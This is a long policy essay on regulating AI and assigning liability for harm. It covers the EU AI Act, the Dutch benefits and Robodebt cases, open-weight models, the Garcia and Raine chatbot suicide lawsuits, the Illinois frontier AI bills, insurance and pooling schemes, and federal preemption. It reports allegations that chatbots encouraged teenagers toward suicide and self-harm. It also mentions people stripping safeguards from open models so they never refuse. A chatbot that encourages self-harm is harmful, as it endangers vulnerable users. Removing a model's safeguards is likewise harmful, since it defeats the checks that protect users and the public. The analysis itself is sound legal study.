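Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. According to the European Parliament and Council, a provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended to make such material, or by failing to take reasonable precautions when this is a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making it. X could argue that it never had that purpose, so a future case like this one would probably depend on xAI's duties as provider. Most people typing the requests would not count as deployers, because the act excludes personal use, so only criminal law would apply to them.

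Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing the existing one. The delay supports her, but the ban covers things that the platform rules miss, including the separate Grok app and small "nudification" apps that don't belong to a large platform. Intermediaries matter for the small apps because a developer can close an app and relaunch it under another name, but still needs somewhere to distribute it. On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

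### When the state is the deployer

The Delphi study grouped governments with regulators and standards bodies, as actors who oversee other people's AI. But in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the state was itself the deployer. Amnesty International reported that officials had to review the cases that the tax authorities' algorithm flagged but were not told why it had given someone a high risk score, so they lacked the information they needed for the review.

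Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with much simpler technology. From 2016, the government compared welfare payments with annual incomes from the tax office. If it didn't know when someone had earned the money, it often spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The system would spread her A$13,000 over the whole year and count A$500 of income for each fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing. The government would then demand money back, and she would have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years before.

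Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging had no proper legal basis. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. No developer's safeguard would have helped, because the calculation worked as the department intended. Officials could have prevented the harm most easily by following the legal advice.

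A law that treats government only as the regulator overlooks the problems that arise when government also deploys AI. The minister who would enforce the rules sits in the same cabinet as the minister counting on the savings from the system. A fine only moves public money between government accounts. The state can also often recover a debt from wages or future benefits before any court has considered it.

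The EU AI Act does better than this, because it treats public benefits as a high-risk field and requires public bodies to assess the effect on rights. The 2026 amendments also let deployers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias. A tax office could therefore use data on ethnicity to check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently, which is hard to do otherwise. But the office would write its own rights assessment. And although the Dutch algorithm would probably count as high-risk today, the act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably not count as AI.

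Colorado's law has the opposite problem. It covers almost any computation, even averaging, that helps make decisions about people, and it lists public benefits among the covered subjects. But it defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado", which doesn't naturally describe a welfare office. It also exempts some activities related to fraud prevention, the stated purpose of the Dutch algorithm.

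For public bodies, a drafter could regulate any automated rule that takes money from people or refuses it to them, whether or not it counts as AI. The agency would have to publish the legal basis before using the rule, have an official check the evidence before sending a demand, and stop collecting during an appeal. A body outside the government, such as an ombudsman who reports to parliament, would need the power to suspend the whole system. The main objection is that some people who did cheat would keep the money for longer. That loss is usually temporary, whereas a family that loses its home over a false debt may never get it back.

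### Open-weight models

The developer of an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download, can't monitor how people use the copies or correct a fault in them. It can prevent harm easily only before it publishes the weights.

In the pharmacy example, the developer could still spend $2 million retraining an open-weight model before release. The pharmacies want correct answers, so they would keep the improvement and the harm would still fall by 60 per cent. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon would remove whatever made the model refuse, so the same spending might prevent almost no deliberate misuse. The developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder for others to reverse, or decide not to publish the model.

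Whoever builds on an open model takes over many of the duties. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) gives the example of a company that turns Llama, Meta's open-weight model, into a tool under its own name, which makes the company a provider under the EU AI Act. But the company can't learn everything about the model by inspecting it, because the weights don't come with a list of the training data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that owning a finished system does not by itself make a company responsible for layers it cannot control. On that principle, the company should be responsible for how its tool behaves with customers, and Meta for the choice of training data.

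The EU exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from writing technical documentation and a guide for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Publishing the weights lets a university examine the model independently and a hospital run it without sending patients' records to another company. Open models may also limit the concentration of power that worried the Delphi panel. But the exemption from writing a guide is hard to justify, because the developer can't contact people who download the model anonymously, and a written warning may be the only way to reach them.

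Those who modify an existing model can also avoid a provider's duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a modifier as the provider of a general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone could publish a version that never refuses a request and still not count as its provider.

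Under a better rule, anyone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result would take on the developer's duties for that version, however little computation they used. Many such people are anonymous, so the rule would also need to require websites that host models to take down versions made for illegal purposes once somebody reports them. Takedowns won't delete copies people have already downloaded, but they make the model harder to find.

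Before publishing a model's weights, the original developer should have to remove the safeguards and test the model as a hostile user would. If the model then writes insulting poems, the developer can publish the weights with a warning. If it gives a novice expert-level help with a pathogen, the developer should keep the weights private and offer the model only through a service that the developer can monitor and switch off.

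## Deciding who pays for harm

If a developer skips required tests and its model then helps someone make a pathogen, the state can fine the developer, but the fine goes to the treasury rather than to the people injured. *Liability* is a legal responsibility to compensate people who were hurt. It normally depends on an injury and a successful claim, whereas a duty set in advance, such as testing before release, applies even if nobody is hurt.

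Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that liability makes good use of what a company knows about its own product. The company, rather than legislators, works out which safeguards are worth their cost, because its own money is at stake. But this fails if victims are unlikely to win in court, a problem that comes up in nearly every case about a chatbot. It also fails if the company could never pay for the harm it might cause, a problem that comes up in any law about catastrophe.

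### Three grounds for a claim

*Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care. If nurses tell a clinic that its triage chatbot keeps missing heart attacks, and the clinic goes on using it, a patient sent home with chest pain has a good claim against the clinic.

*Product liability* depends on a defect, which may be in the product's design or in missing warnings. A companion app that plays romantic roles with anyone, and cannot detect that a user is 12, arguably has a defective design.

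Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to blasting with explosives. If a state applied it to the release of a model that can provide expert-level information about pathogens, the developer would pay for an outbreak the model helped cause, even if the developer had run every available test.

Strict liability and negligence overlap. Product liability in American law is often called strict because the injured person need not prove carelessness. In design cases, though, many courts ask whether the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether it was careful.

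Companies object that nobody knows what reasonable care means for AI. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for online businesses, opposed a Louisiana bill that would have applied a "reasonable care" standard to software with a personalised or interactive experience. It warned that the bill could cover hobbyists' apps as well as AI tools. This is a fair objection to the bill's breadth but a weaker one to the standard itself, which courts have long applied to doctors and drivers without a complete list of what each must do. Strict liability would remove the argument about care, but it would make developers liable for harm they could not have prevented, and some useful models might never reach the market.

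### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. In a product case, the claimant must show that the product was defective instead of showing a breach of duty. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the claimant must still prove causation.

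Suppose the pupil whose school chatbot encouraged her to stop eating makes a claim. The developer can say that its model behaved well until another firm tuned it. The tuning firm can blame the school for ignoring an alert, and the school can say that the pupil was ill before she opened the app. All of them may be telling the truth. Courts can divide the damages when an injury has several causes, but the pupil has to connect each defendant to her injury, and she may not even know that the tuning firm exists.

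Statistical evidence can make it even harder to decide who should pay. Suppose that among 1,000 vulnerable teenagers, 10 would be admitted to hospital with an eating disorder without using the chatbot, and 15 would be admitted if they all used it. The chatbot would have caused five admissions, but the chance that it caused any particular patient's admission would be 5 in 15, or 33 per cent. Civil courts generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so on this evidence alone all 15 would lose. If 25 teenagers were admitted instead, the chance would be 15 in 25, or 60 per cent, and all 25 could win, including the 10 who would have fallen ill anyway. Chat logs help because they may record what the chatbot told a particular patient and what she did next.

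California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that other people share the fault.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented or imitated personalities. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google before starting Character.AI and later returned to Google. Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app to make children dependent on it and had done too little to protect them.

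The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service rather than a product and that the US constitution's protection of free speech covered what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component of the app.

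This ruling was on a motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. It did not find Character.AI to blame, though people often describe it that way. Garcia still had to prove the allegations, and the defendants could have raised free speech again later.

On 7 January 2026, before a jury had heard the evidence, the parties in Garcia's case told the court that they had agreed to settle. The agreement covered Character.AI, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreement as "in principle". The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or show good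 cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

A settlement can compensate a family sooner than a trial and spare them from hearing strangers argue over a child's messages. But it doesn't establish fault or causation, and it binds only the parties. Other judges may still find Judge Conway's ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it because it is a trial court's decision.

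### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (Tech Justice Law, 2025), published by an organisation that brings such cases, summarised their allegation that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and assisted his plans. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) sets out seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, over ChatGPT's design and its lack of warnings, and two allege negligence on the same grounds. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and the losses Adam could have sued for had he lived.

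The parents pleaded the same facts as both strict liability and negligence claims so that one could succeed if the other failed. The negligence claims may survive even if the court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, and a jury that thinks OpenAI took reasonable care could still find the design defective.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 by denying that ChatGPT had caused the death and saying that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that the company also argued that Adam had broken its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer,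 Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The defence about Adam's history is serious, because a jury has to ask what would have happened without the chatbot. The defence about the terms of service seems much weaker. Under product law, companies are generally expected to design for foreseeable misuse, and a rule against asking about suicide is decent evidence that OpenAI foresaw such questions. The 100 referrals could help either side, since they suggest both that a safeguard was working and that the system kept detecting a danger but carried on with the conversation.

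No verdict or settlement in *Raine* had been reported by mid-October 2026, so these are still allegations and defences. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February coordinated several other suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over, but doesn't decide whether the company owes damages. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law announced three further suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

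One dispute also concerns a victim who wasn't part of the conversation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state court is considering whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal court is considering whether it contributed to his. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case in favour of the state case, because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. The usual defences about users are harder to apply to Adams's claim, because she can't have broken the terms of a service she wasn't using. But her claim also requires proof that the chatbot's words contributed to her son's decision to attack her.

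Judged by the individual-harm conception, the suits have had some success even without a verdict. OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts about possible distress, which Metz dates to after the Raine suit. No regulator had to foresee the problem first. But the suits require a family with the chat logs, a lawyer and the strength to spend years in court. They also do little for someone like the foreign applicant whom the Dutch benefits system cleared, because a court would find almost no loss to compensate.

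### Europe's easier route to proof

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) changes the rules of proof for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, so a European court need not repeat the first argument in *Garcia*. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

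An injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but gets more help. Suppose a Belgian family brings a claim like the Raines'. If they offer enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, perhaps including its safety tests. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

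This ties liability to duties set in advance, because a company's breach of the AI Act can help a victim win. Postponing the act's high-risk rules therefore also makes some claims harder to win, since companies have fewer duties to breach until those rules apply.

The directive also deals sensibly with harm that has several contributors. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole sum from either, and the companies can divide the cost between themselves. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as its manufacturer. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, though a court may reduce the award if the victim was also at fault.

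Under the directive, damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of private property or data. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't count by themselves. An ordinary deployer isn't a manufacturer, so the directive doesn't give a claimant a new case against a welfare office that relied on a flawed score.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill part of this gap. It would have covered fault-based claims, including those against deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so. Opponents had argued that the new product rules made a second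 directive unnecessary. That is plausible when a chatbot injures its user, but the product rules don't help a person who loses a benefit or a loan because of a system somebody else operates. That person must rely on national law, and the rules of proof vary by country.

### The Illinois contest

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

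To earn this protection, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a transparency report. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and danger thresholds, and the bill set no minimum standard for either. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's code for general-purpose models or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. A developer didn't have to publish anything new for a model if it foresaw no material difference in risk from one it had already evaluated.

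OpenAI backed the bill. It told Wired that this approach would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses have the technology, as Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. The case for the bill is stronger than its critics allowed. A developer can't control every criminal who uses its model, and unlimited liability for their crimes might keep valuable systems off the market. Protection from lawsuits also gives companies a reason to publish their methods without the state having to pursue them.

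Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This is an exaggeration, because the bill did not protect reckless developers or cover any harm below its thresholds, including the deaths in the chatbot cases. But, oddly, a developer could have owed less for causing more deaths. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to fix a known fault, and its model, acting alone, disables hospital equipment. If 99 people die and a court awards $5 million for each, the developer owes $495 million. If one more person dies, the developer owes nothing to any of the 100 families, provided it was not reckless.

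Anat Lior, a law professor who works on AI liability, told Munis that fault typically doesn't matter in the law on highly dangerous activities, so a test of intention or recklessness sets the bar very low. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". An early liability shield may also be hard to remove. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a related point to a Senate committee about Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He said in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) that Congress wrote the law for a narrow problem, and that people now rightly criticise it for enabling unchecked harms.

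Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have banned large frontier developers from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and required yearly audits. It also required large chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting children. Munis writes that developers would be "held liable" under this bill if a model severely harmed a child, but the text gives families no claim, only penalties that the attorney general alone can recover. The definition of a child safety risk also mentions only chatbots that a frontier developer operates, so a smaller company with a companion app might have had to publish a plan even though none of the app's risks met the definition.

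Neither bill had passed by late May, when senators advanced a third, SB 315. By then, OpenAI seemed to have noticed that the politics of regulation were shifting, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Both companies supported SB 315, the Daily Herald reported when the governor signed it. Its amendments clarified that the act creates no civil liability, WTTW reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The table compares the three bills. The penalties for SB 315 come from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the outcome of SB 3444 from the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and the status of SB 3261 from FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026).

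| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' claims | Removes many claims for critical harms | Creates no new claim | Creates no new claim |
| Release of a dangerous model | No ban | Banned if the catastrophic risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Highest penalty for a large developer | None stated | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Outcome | Returned to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May, with no recorded vote | Still in committee on 15 May | Enacted in July 2026 |

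The clause in SB 315 is much milder than the shield in SB 3444. It stops people from suing over a breach of the new act but leaves their existing negligence and product liability claims intact. Requests from Anthropic and others shaped the package of amendments, though WTTW does not attribute this clause to anyone in particular. Neither company got a law that makes developers pay victims more than before.

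### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a state that preserves every legal claim can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). This problem weakens both prevention and compensation.

Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $10 million a year would halve the chance and so prevent $25 million of expected harm, which makes it well worth buying for society as a whole. The developer makes a different calculation, because it can't lose more than it owns:

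| Developer's assets | Expected yearly payment without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Developer's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

A developer that cares only about money will therefore not buy the safeguard if it has less than $20 billion. The one with $2 billion would have to spend $10 million to save $1 million. The one with $100 billion can pay for the whole catastrophe, so its interests match society's, provided the victims are sure to win. If they have only a 30 per cent chance of proving their case, its saving falls to $7.5 million and it won't buy the safeguard either. Under a shield like the one in SB 3444, a developer that was merely negligent would save nothing by buying it.

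Even the leading AI companies might be unable to pay for a catastrophe they caused. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was set to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. But a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and it would collapse if the company's model killed thousands of people. A large company could also release its riskiest model through a subsidiary that owns very little.

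Legislators could require every developer to buy the safeguard. This works regardless of a developer's assets, but only if legislators know that the safeguard exists and roughly what it does. The proposals below are meant to preserve developers' own incentive to look for safeguards.

### Compulsory insurance

A state could require insurance for the release of any powerful model. In the example, the smaller developer would need $48 billion of cover on top of its own $2 billion. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $48 million a year without the safeguard and $24 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $24 million in premiums and $1 million on its own exposure, so it would be worth $25 million to the developer, the same as to society.

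Insurers can also act as inspectors. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, examined the boilers it insured because an explosion would cost it money. Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn which ones were dangerous. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and an insurer that can't tell whether a safeguard works has no reason to cut the premium for using it. Insurers have been cautious about even much smaller AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

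The larger obstacle is the amount of cover. No single insurer is likely to stake $50 billion on one developer, so legislators would probably settle for less. If they required $1 billion of cover, the safeguard would save the insurer and the smaller developer only $1.5 million between them, and neither would pay $10 million for it. The cover and the developer's assets would have to total $20 billion to make the safeguard worth buying. A $1 billion policy could still compensate people after ordinary accidents.

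### A shared pool, as for nuclear power

American nuclear operators faced the same difficulty, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each reactor's operator now buys about $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

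The act limits liability, as SB 3444 would have done, but it also provides a fund to pay victims, and operators give up many of their usual legal defences after a sufficiently serious accident. Under SB 3444, families in a catastrophe would have received only access to documents on a website in return for the limit on liability.

A pool also gives companies a reason to watch one another. Suppose five AI developers agree to split the $50 billion equally, so that each would owe $10 billion. A developer that paid for the $10 million safeguard would get only $5 million of the saving, so it would lose money by adopting it. But the other four would save $20 million between them, and they could make the safeguard a condition of membership. This arrangement is similar to the mutual insurance company that one member of the Delphi panel suggested.

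The analogy with nuclear power is imperfect. More than 90 American reactors can share a loss, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A developer with $2 billion couldn't honour a promise to pay $10 billion, so it would have to stay out of the pool and perhaps out of the business. Established companies might use safety conditions to exclude a rival, so a competition authority would have to check the rules. Reactors also operate under strict federal licences, so their safety has never depended on the pool alone.

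### Charging for near misses

Weil proposed a different solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers strictly liable for certain harms from advanced AI and require insurance that increases with a model's potential for harm. He would also let courts award *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation, when a small accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. Developers would pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, through these smaller cases, because they couldn't afford the damages if one occurred.

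Suppose that for every $50 billion catastrophe there are 100 smaller accidents with the same cause, each of which does $1 million of harm. The smaller developer can pay only $2 billion of the damage from a catastrophe, which leaves $48 billion unpaid. The court divides that by 100 and adds the result, $480 million, to the compensation for each small accident as punitive damages. Since the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance, the developer expects a small accident about once every ten years, and the punitive damages cost it $48 million a year on average. If the safeguard halves both kinds of event, it saves the developer an average of $24 million a year in punitive damages and about $1 million in ordinary liability. These savings exceed the safeguard's $10 million cost, so the developer now has a financial reason to adopt it.

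This depends on the figure of 100, which a court would have to estimate for a disaster that has never occurred. Each award should be $4.8 billion if the true ratio is 10, which is more than the developer has, and $4.8 million if it is 10,000. Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by that much. The developer might also find a cheap way to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, and some catastrophes may have no smaller version to learn from.

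American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or something close to it, but Weil would allow them without it. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The multiple in the example is 480. If the award were limited to nine times the compensation, the safeguard would save the developer only another $450,000 a year. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. A legislature might avoid some of these limits by charging the sum as a regulatory fee, but it would then need an agency that can make the estimate.

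Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, according to Munis. Drafters of such bills should expect companies to settle. A developer facing $480 million in damages over a $1 million injury can offer the victim $20 million to end the case before a jury hears about the near miss, and most people would accept. The bill could let the attorney general claim the damages beyond the victim's injury separately and pay them into a public compensation fund, so that a private settlement wouldn't cancel them. Developers would then have a strong motive to conceal near misses, so the penalty for concealing one would have to be higher than the charge for reporting it.

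## Dividing authority among governments

An attorney general who fines a developer works for one state, but the developer's customers live in all fifty and in most other countries. Legislators therefore have to decide which level of government should make the rules, and which public body, if any, may order a company to switch a model off. These decisions are separate, because a country could leave most rules to its states and still let one national official stop a model.

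### The case for national rules

A pathogen made in Nevada with a model's help could kill people in Ohio, who had no vote on Nevada's precautions. Nevada would pay for the supervision of the developer while other states got most of the benefit, so it would probably supervise too little. State agencies also lack the classified intelligence about weapons that federal testers can use. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, defends state AI laws but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

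Companies mostly argue for a single standard. In the same debate, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complained about laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it can use to do so. A company may be unable to meet both requirements. Rules that differ without conflicting are less of a problem. If one state gives developers 15 days to report a stolen model and another gives them 72 hours, a company can comply with both by reporting within 72 hours.

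Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that large companies can afford lawyers to handle many different state rules but start-ups can't. This is a good argument against laws that cover every firm with a chatbot, but a weak one against SB 53 and laws modeled on it, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The economist also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. That count overstates how much state rules differ for frontier developers, since California, New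 York and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost the same words.

### The case for state rules

California had a frontier AI law in September 2025, while Congress still had not passed one by early December 2026. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and later states did improve on California's text. New York required more detail, and Illinois added audits.

The comparison of states to laboratories has limits, because a developer will usually write one safety framework and use it everywhere. Nobody can then compare safety in Illinois with safety in a state that has no law. State experiments can still show whether a bill can pass and whether companies can comply with it. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that there was no evidence AI companies were unable to follow existing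 state laws.

States have a stronger claim to authority over harms that happen locally. They already run schools and child protection services, and their prosecutors handle most fraud. Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under his division, states would handle most of the harms covered by the individual-harm conception of AI safety, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks.

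This division of authority works only if the federal government acts. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If states left catastrophic risk to Congress now, no American law would deal with it.

### How Washington has tried to override the states

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state laws by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress, through Executive Order 14365 of December 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.

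Butler argued that a president has no power to cancel state laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, made the same point (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the suits against it (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The threat of federal action can therefore weaken a state law even if the legal theory behind the threat is wrong.

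The White House put more direct pressure on Fiefia's own bill, HB 286. The bill would have required developers above California's coverage thresholds to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they had a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

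The letter had no legal force, and it is hard to reconcile with the administration's earlier promises. David Sacks, Trump's top AI adviser, had said in December that the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety. But the White House called the whole bill unfixable, which ruled out keeping even the child protection plans. In June, Fiefia unseated a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

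### From a ceiling to a floor

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Carson objected that the draft would create a federal ceiling, which, unlike a federal floor, stops states from demanding more than federal law does. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, signed a letter warning that companies would use the draft in court to get state measures struck down.

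In July, the two representatives put their rules for frontier models into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate deployers, protect minors and set rules for their own use of AI. SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law, would probably survive where it protects minors. Most of SB 53 would not survive, since Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of the clause.

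In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain a federally licensed assessor, who would judge whether their precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The three state laws let each company decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Under the bill, state attorneys general could also request developers' reports and sue over violations.

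The clause on state laws has several drafting problems. Courts would have to decide whether "new" obligations include those in existing laws. The bar on state incident-reporting rules refers to any "AI model", although the bill's own reporting duties begin at 10²⁶ operations. If thieves stole the small virology model from the earlier example, no federal rule would require its developer to report the theft, and a state might not be allowed to require it either. Federal officials could raise the bill's coverage thresholds but not lower them, even though better training methods keep making smaller models more capable. The July bill has no end date and covers fewer subjects than the June draft, which had the three-year limit that Fiefia criticized when he said "three years is a lifetime in AI".

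On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. More protective state laws would remain in force, and weaker ones would be overridden. If federal law allowed 15 days to report a stolen model, a state's 72-hour deadline would stand and another state's 30-day deadline would not.

Other comparisons are harder. A state might require a public report within 30 days when federal law requires a confidential one within 15. The state's rule is slower but informs more people, and somebody would have to decide which is more protective. Butler suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and that courts set aside a state rule only if it directly conflicts with federal law. This would avoid most of these disputes and solve Schruers's problem with contradictory rules, though companies would still have to follow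 several sets of rules that differ without contradicting each other.

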